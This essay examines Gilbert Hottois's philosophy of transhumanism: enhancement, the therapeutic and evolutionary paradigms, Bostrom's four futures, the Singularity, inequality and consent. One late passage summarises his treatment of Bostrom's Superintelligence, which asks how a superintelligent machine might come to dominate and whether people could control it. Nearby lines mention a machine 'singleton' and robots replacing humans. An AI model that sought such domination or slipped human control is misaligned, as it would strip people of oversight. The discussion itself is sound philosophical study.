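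Hottois himself reports that Huxley, who named transhumanism, hoped to improve people chiefly through education and "spiritual development", and apart from eugenics said almost nothing about applying technology to them. Half of Hottois's charge against traditional humanists therefore applies to Huxley too. Hottois explains that hardly any technical means of transforming human beings existed until the middle of the twentieth century, but this excuses most earlier humanists as well as Huxley.

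### A diagnosis for a pill

Under the therapeutic paradigm, a healthy person who wants a drug for concentration first needs a diagnosis. Hottois, following Bostrom, adds that the paradigm slows research, because scientists cannot get money to study enhancement directly and have to present their work as a search for treatments. Bostrom wanted regulators to judge such drugs by their effect on well-being instead of requiring that they treat a disease.

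Hottois traced the therapeutic paradigm to the ancient idea that doctors restore a natural balance. He thought people were now trying to save this paradigm by stretching the words "health" and "suffering" to cover whatever patients wanted. He proposed placing it within the evolutionary paradigm, which treats humanity as a changing product of evolution that may continue to evolve through technology. Healing would then be one kind of improvement among others.

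He is right that a rule that makes healthy people pretend to be ill is bad. Requiring a disease does serve a purpose, though, because a regulator can tolerate serious side effects in a drug for a serious illness. A healthy student has no illness to weigh against them, so Bostrom's standard would need another way to measure the benefit. The team that reported to the European Parliament in 2009 also worried that people would start to think of themselves in terms of molecules and overlook their relations with others. Replacing an older idea of nature with Darwin's does not solve either problem.

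### Why has evolution not done it already?

Ryuichi Ida, a Japanese bioethicist, appeals to nature differently from Kass or Fukuyama. He draws on an Eastern tradition in which every living thing, from a plant to a person, has a spirit inseparable from its body. In this view, illness disturbs a natural harmony, and medicine should restore it by natural means if possible. Ida accepts modern medicine as long as it serves this purpose, but he rejects artificial improvements beyond what nature has given.

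Hottois contrasts this with a test proposed by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who believe there are "grains of truth" in the saying that nature knows best. Anyone who proposes an improvement should first explain why evolution has not already selected it. Perhaps conditions have changed: genes for storing fat once protected people from famine but now make them obese. Perhaps people now value something that selection did not favour, such as universal compassion, which could have been a handicap in a constant violent struggle for survival. Or perhaps biology could not produce the improvement, as with a titanium exoskeleton.

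A memory pill shows how the test might work. If a better memory uses more energy, our ancestors may not have had enough food to sustain one. Well-fed people do, so the pill would pass. But forgetting may also clear away useless details or allow grief to fade, in which case evolution has left us with an imperfect memory for a reason that still applies. Researchers would have to find out which explanation is correct, which is difficult because explanations about prehistory are easier to invent than to check. The test is still useful because it makes anyone who proposes an enhancement look for hidden drawbacks.

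It does not fully answer Ida, who asks people to respect a harmony even when they could disturb it without bad consequences. Hottois replies that evolution does not support the picture of a static, balanced nature. His reply counts against a cosmic harmony, but an individual body can still be easy to upset, so Bostrom and Sandberg's test is worth applying.

### Consensus without dogma

In the 2002 essay, Hottois says that rules and stable points of reference are indispensable, and that without them societies fall into anarchy and individuals into madness. But he disagrees with Pierre Legendre, a French legal historian and psychoanalyst, who thought people need absolute prohibitions even if these rest on fictions. Hottois doubts that such fictions can still work in a multicultural society that technology keeps changing.

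Hottois preferred the American response to human reproductive cloning in 1997 to the French one. The French ethics committee issued a "vehement, categorical and definitive" moral condemnation. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, reporting to President Clinton, agreed on a moratorium of a few years, after which the question would have to be discussed again. Both bodies opposed cloning a human being at that time, but the American commission based its position on the unknown biological risks of a clumsy technique and on deep public disagreement, and it acknowledged that even theologians were divided.

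People with different beliefs can accept a moratorium on these grounds, whereas a ban that rests on the essence of man requires them to share a metaphysics. Hottois also feared that making cloning a crime against humanity could threaten free discussion, because a philosopher who criticised the reasons for the ban might seem to be inciting the crime. He insisted that he was not trying to encourage cloning.

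His preference is reasonable for a committee that has to advise a government of mixed opinions. Its weakness is that much of the agreement depends on the technique being dangerous. Habermas asks about a child whose genetic alteration went exactly as planned, and a moratorium only postpones that question.

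## Transhumanism without prophecy or utopia, 2013 to 2017

Hottois opposed prohibition, and he set out what he wanted instead in *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014), in the Bogotá lectures of 2013 and 2015, and in *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (2017). The lectures are a fair guide to the books because he reused sentences across them. For example, Missa quotes a passage near the end of the 2017 book describing transhumanism as a humanism, religious and secular, that can absorb the revolutions of technoscience and face the immense time of evolution. Hottois had said almost exactly this in 2015.

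### A conditional yes

Hottois answered yes to the question in the 2014 title, on conditions he listed in the 2015 lecture. Transhumanists may pursue improvement indefinitely if they proceed with the greatest prudence and keep certain values of the older humanisms. These include individual liberty, pluralism, tolerance, solidarity, equality, justice and hope without dogma. He said these values should guide technoscience, though they do not come from it. He also wanted them to remain open to influence from science. Evidence that an animal suffers, for instance, may change people's view of who deserves their solidarity.

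The conditions make his answer partly true by definition. In 2013 he had identified progressive humanism with transhumanism "well understood", so a transhumanist who cares nothing for equality has, on that wording, misunderstood transhumanism. This definition doesn't settle whether actual transhumanists keep these values, and Hottois had doubts about quite a few of them.

### Bostrom's four futures

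Hottois's main reason for preferring transhumanism comes from Bostrom's essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009), which sorts the possible futures of the species into four kinds. Humanity may become extinct. Civilisation may repeatedly collapse and recover. It may reach a plateau and stay there, perhaps because a very stable government uses surveillance to prevent change. Or people may go on changing themselves until their descendants are posthuman.

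Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse and a lasting plateau become less likely the further ahead one looks, since each requires civilisation to stay within a narrow range. The cumulative chances of extinction and of posthumanity can only grow. If the risk of extinction were one per cent a century, the risk over ten thousand years would be about 63 per cent. Bostrom also conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide.

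Hottois remarked that this range of futures is hardly optimistic. He called the outlook of thoughtful transhumanists a "rational and voluntarist pessimism", and their programme the least bad choice for the future of our civilisation. He cited the philosopher Mark Walker, who had called transhumanism the best bet for preventing civilisation's extinction. In the table of contents of the 2017 book, Hottois lists a section on "the least risky hypothesis" and another on an optimism that is aware of risks, which he describes as "voluntarist and rational", the same adjectives he had used for the pessimism.

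The inference is weaker than it looks. Bostrom's argument concerns what is likely over a very long time, and a likely outcome may still be a bad one. Posthumans could also become extinct. More importantly, technology is one of the possible causes of extinction, so enhancement is the least risky course only if it removes more danger than it adds. Hottois did not compare these dangers in the lectures. Delay also doesn't commit a society to a plateau, because waiting two centuries before altering embryos is a short pause on Bostrom's timescale.

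The four futures count against the hope of preserving humanity unchanged forever, but they give much less support to any particular enhancement now. In 2013 Hottois also pointed out that Bostrom treats the species as having a single fate, although humans, transhumans and several kinds of posthuman might exist at once, especially if some left the Earth.

### The Singularity and superintelligence

Hottois had little patience with transhumanists who give dates for their predictions. Their favourite prediction is the Singularity, a supposed point at which accelerating technology, above all machines more intelligent than people, would transform the world. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a director of engineering at Google, took it further. According to Stanislas Deprez's *Humain, transhumain* (2018), a review of Hottois's last book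 on the subject, Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 there will be immortal humans with tiny robots in place of their organs.

In 2015 Hottois cited the prediction of a nearby Singularity as an example of the short-termism and prophecy widespread in transhumanist writing. He thought futurist marketing dulled the philosophical imagination. He also criticised "techno-mystical" writers for hiding the stubborn facts of evolution and technology behind theology and myth. The charge of short-termism applies to more than a fringe, since by his account the World Transhumanist Association's founding documents promise radical changes within a few decades or a century.

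Hottois preferred to think in millions of years. In a line Missa quotes from the 2017 book, he wrote that the very distant posthuman future will differ from us as much as we differ from Palaeozoic forms of life. Missa adds that actual research is laborious and provisional, which suits a modest transhumanism better than a utopian one. Hottois's long view is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know where evolution is going, but it does not show that nothing drastic can happen by 2045. A forecast about machines has to be judged on evidence about machines, which the slowness of biological evolution does not provide.

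In 2013 Hottois dismissed most of Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). The paper argues that unguided competition might eliminate everything people do for its own sake, such as art and play, because those who spend time on it would lose to those who do not. To prevent this, Bostrom proposed a "singleton", a single power in control of the whole world, which could be a democratic world government or a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine. Hottois liked that Bostrom had started from evolution and still arrived at ethics and politics. Otherwise he found only "rather trivial ideas" in more or less new words, supported by a banal science-fiction imagination.

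He did not explain why they were trivial. He raised the danger himself a few pages later, when he warned that people might apply evolutionary thinking brutally. The singleton is easier to criticise, and Bostrom admitted that it might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

By 2017 Hottois was giving machines much more space. The table of contents shows nearly forty pages (247–284) on what he called an "autonomous posthumanist current". He began with Vinge and the debate over the Singularity, then took up Kurzweil's optimism, his relation to religion and the Singularity University he co-founded. The last part covers Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): how a superintelligent machine might arise, how it might come to dominate, and whether people could control it physically or ethically. It ends with a section on plausibility and risks. The length shows that Hottois was interested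 in these ideas, but not that he agreed with them. He was writing in 2017, so none of this is a judgement on today's AI systems.

### Opaque devices and open-ended experiments

Hottois agreed with much of what the philosopher Andy Clark wrote about people and their tools. Someone who walks with a stick soon feels the ground at its tip and stops noticing the stick. Clark thinks implants, and even a "smart city" that adapts to each inhabitant, could become part of a person in the same way. He regards language as the first technology of this kind, and human beings as natural-born cyborgs.

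Hottois thought Clark was too confident. The easier such devices are to use, the less their users seem to know about how they work, who controls them and what else they do. States or companies may run the devices and constantly monitor ordinary users, who have no power over them. People do not understand their own brains either, as Clark can reply, but no company can update a person's brain or withdraw it from service. Hottois had already feared such dependence in Bibel's intelligent city, and a memory implant could create it too.

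Another worry was experimentation for its own sake. The historian of science Andrew Pickering distinguishes two kinds of posthumanism. In the "teleological" kind, people rebuild their bodies to serve a mind that keeps its Enlightenment aims. In the "experimental" kind, which he prefers, they may change their emotions, perception and social life without knowing where this will lead. Pickering thinks we might become "something more interesting and fun than we are today".

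Hottois saw the same temptation among transhumanists, who often hesitate between the words "improvement" and "transformation". He wanted the aim of improvement to restrain the taste for change, yet he shared some of that taste himself. Deprez reports that in the 2017 book Hottois repeatedly says that experiment, and not theory alone, will have to settle the questions transhumanism raises. Hottois also gives much space to artists and engineers who alter themselves. The Australian artist Stelarc had an ear grafted onto his forearm, and the British engineer Kevin Warwick had a chip implanted in his arm that let him open a door from a distance.

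These men experimented on themselves, whereas a parent who alters an embryo to see what will happen experiments on somebody else. Hottois's conditions of liberty and solidarity give him a reason to object to this, but Pickering's freedom from any fixed goal does not.

At the end of the 2013 lecture, Hottois called the evolutionary paradigm itself "dangerous", because people could apply it in a simplistic, brutal and unfeeling way and create a posthuman world that was in fact barbaric. He thought nobody could remove this risk entirely, because transhumanism always involves some experiment. He had just discussed Hughes's worry about hard-line evolutionists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Hughes, Moravec does not care whether robots replace humans, since he regards such succession as the natural order.

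Hottois's remedy was to combine evolution with values from religious, philosophical and secular traditions. This was a large concession to the humanists he had accused of ignoring Darwin. He had to go back to the older humanisms because evolutionary theory explains how weaker creatures disappear but gives no reason to protect them.

### Who gets enhanced?

His discussion of inequality drew on *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and three colleagues. They distinguish a social lottery, which decides the family and class a child is born into, from a natural lottery, which distributes health and talent. States have long tried to compensate for both with money, free care and special schooling. If genetic techniques became safe, Buchanan argues, justice would sometimes require people to correct the natural lottery, beginning with diseases and disabilities that social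 reform cannot remove.

Some disabled people fear this would stigmatise them, and that public support would fall as their numbers fell. Buchanan accepts that the risk is real but replies that people also have an interest in not being disabled. He wants the state to regulate the market, pay for some services and guard against exclusion. Hottois seems to have become slightly more cautious about the science. In 2013, presenting Buchanan's case, he said that genetics "will" bring a growing ability to correct natural inequalities. In the 2014 book, as quoted in Prodige Audrey Oloumou's *La valeur cognitive du transhumanisme* (2023), he wrote that it "should" do so.

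Transhumanists usually concede that the rich will get enhancements first. They point out that the rich also got glasses, telephones and computers first, and that these later became cheap. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who buys a telephone ten years late can still call everyone else, while children with enhanced memories may have taken the best school places and jobs by the time others can afford the same enhancement. People already born may also be unable to get a genetic change that is made to embryos.

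The philosopher Christine Overall wants supporters of enhancement to show beforehand that access can be arranged without putting disadvantaged groups at a greater disadvantage. Hottois reported that many transhumanists agree with her in principle but do not see how to meet this demand immediately. They do not think it justifies banning enhancement, and they expect a long period of democratic vigilance that "will not go without harm".

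Hughes's plan for state-backed access is the most definite answer. But he also warns that democracies would make a fatal mistake by giving up the research, because authoritarian states would gain dangerous advantages. This argument for hurrying is hard to reconcile with Hottois's demand for the greatest prudence.

### The right to refuse

Transhumanists promise that nobody will have to be enhanced. Deprez objects that this freedom is empty where people compete for jobs. If other applicants take a drug that lets them work longer, an applicant who declines it may lose the job to them, even though no law requires her to take it. Hottois made the problem worse by presenting improvement as "a right and a duty of the individual" in a heading of the 2017 book.

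The best reply starts from a distinction in the transhumanist literature, which Hottois had reported in 2013. Some enhancements, such as better health, are good in themselves. Others, such as extra height, are positional and help a person only if other people lack them. Transhumanists propose to encourage the first kind and play down the second. A society could then subsidise resistance to disease and forbid employers to ask workers to take stimulants, much as it limits working hours.

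Deprez overlooks this when he says that enhancement for all is their only answer to a two-tier society. But a drug for concentration belongs to both classes, because it helps a student both understand chemistry and outperform her classmates. An employer can obey the law and still promote whoever produces most. Deprez's objection therefore still holds in the cases that matter most, and Hottois's condition of equality would require much more regulation of work than he described.

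Stefan Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, argues that neoliberalism relies on a digital consumer who adopts identities that suit the system, and that this consumer descends from the free individual of liberal humanism. Others and institutions address people and assign them a position in society before they can choose one. If so, a worker may sincerely want the drug because her workplace has taught her to want it. Consent is therefore a weak safeguard when Hottois's other conditions are missing. Such wishes are not necessarily false, though, and the same reasoning would cast doubt on a wish to stay natural.

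In a 2020 book on Hottois and human ontology, another critic sees an absolute danger to humanity and demands political regulation to preserve the "idea of man". Hottois accepted regulation, but he would have asked whose idea the state would enforce in a society of many religions and philosophies. However, he could hardly have rejected regulation to preserve people's capacity for ethics, which he had himself wanted to preserve in 1984 and which a law could protect without defining human nature.

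### Endless progress and an opaque future

Hottois insisted that transhumanism, properly understood, is not a utopia. For him, a utopia is a perfect society in which history ends, whereas improvement without limit has no final state. Deprez answers that transhumanists believe in indefinite progress and try to change the present in light of that vision, which is enough to make them utopians. He also doubts that Kurzweil's predictions differ much from those of a religious prophet.

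Part of this dispute is about the word "utopian". By Deprez's standard, anyone who acts now for the sake of a distant and better future is a utopian, including people who plant forests. But his point about Kurzweil is sound. Hottois acknowledged the movement's "utopian rhetoric" and then described the philosophy he thought it ought to have. The idea of endless progress also has its own danger, because someone who promises improvement for ever can explain away every failure as a stage, whereas a prediction for 2045 can be shown to be wrong in 2046. Hottois's prudence guards against this only if people are prepared to stop.

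A deeper difficulty comes from Hottois's own earlier work. In 1984 he described a future that nobody can foresee or direct. In 2015 he still called the future "vertiginously open and opaque", but in the same passage he gave human beings the task of indefinitely orienting it towards the better. In a passage quoted by Oloumou from the 2014 book, he describes transhumanists as concerned with an evolution that man "must henceforth take charge of". He was reporting their view, but he had once mocked Toffler for the same idea.

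The two positions are compatible over short periods. A government can reduce infant deaths without knowing what medicine will be like in a thousand years, and it can withdraw a treatment that turns out badly. In 2013 Hottois described our influence on the future as "weak but not zero", which is much less than control and a little more than he had allowed in 1984.

The task makes little sense over millions of years. Beings as remote from us as we are from Palaeozoic animals may not share our idea of what is better, and we could not hold them to it. Each generation can try to leave the next one freer and less prone to suffering, but it cannot ensure that later generations will continue in the same direction. Hottois probably knew this. He ended the 2015 lecture by defining humanist transhumanism as the will to choose the better "in spite of everything", which does not require a forecast.

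### Was Hottois a transhumanist?

Deprez observes that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist in the 2017 book, though he clearly sympathises with the movement. Deprez places him near the "technoprogressives", who want as much individual liberty as possible but take warnings about inequality seriously. Missa, without hesitation, calls Hottois a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence until his death. He relies especially on a 2017 passage in which Hottois proposes that an ethically aware reshaping of human beings is the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants.

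Hottois spent many pages explaining other people's views, which are easy to mistake for his own. Oloumou, for example, credits him with the idea that humanity in its present form is a comparatively early phase of development. The sentence is a translation from the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Hottois had quoted in English in 2013.

At the end of that lecture, however, Hottois said he was himself convinced that the risks, though considerable, do not justify rejecting enhancement or the transhumanist idea. He was by then a transhumanist, if that means someone who thinks people should be free to improve themselves indefinitely by technology. Deprez comes close to agreeing when he refers in passing to "his transhumanism".

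Missa's dates are less convincing. Hottois's boyhood love of science fiction was not yet a position on enhancement, and in 2002 he had not heard of the transhumanist movement. The critic who wants to protect the idea of man places the conversion later, in a period the critic calls Hottois's second scientific life. This later date fits the published record better, although the closing lines of the 1976 thesis already show the attraction.
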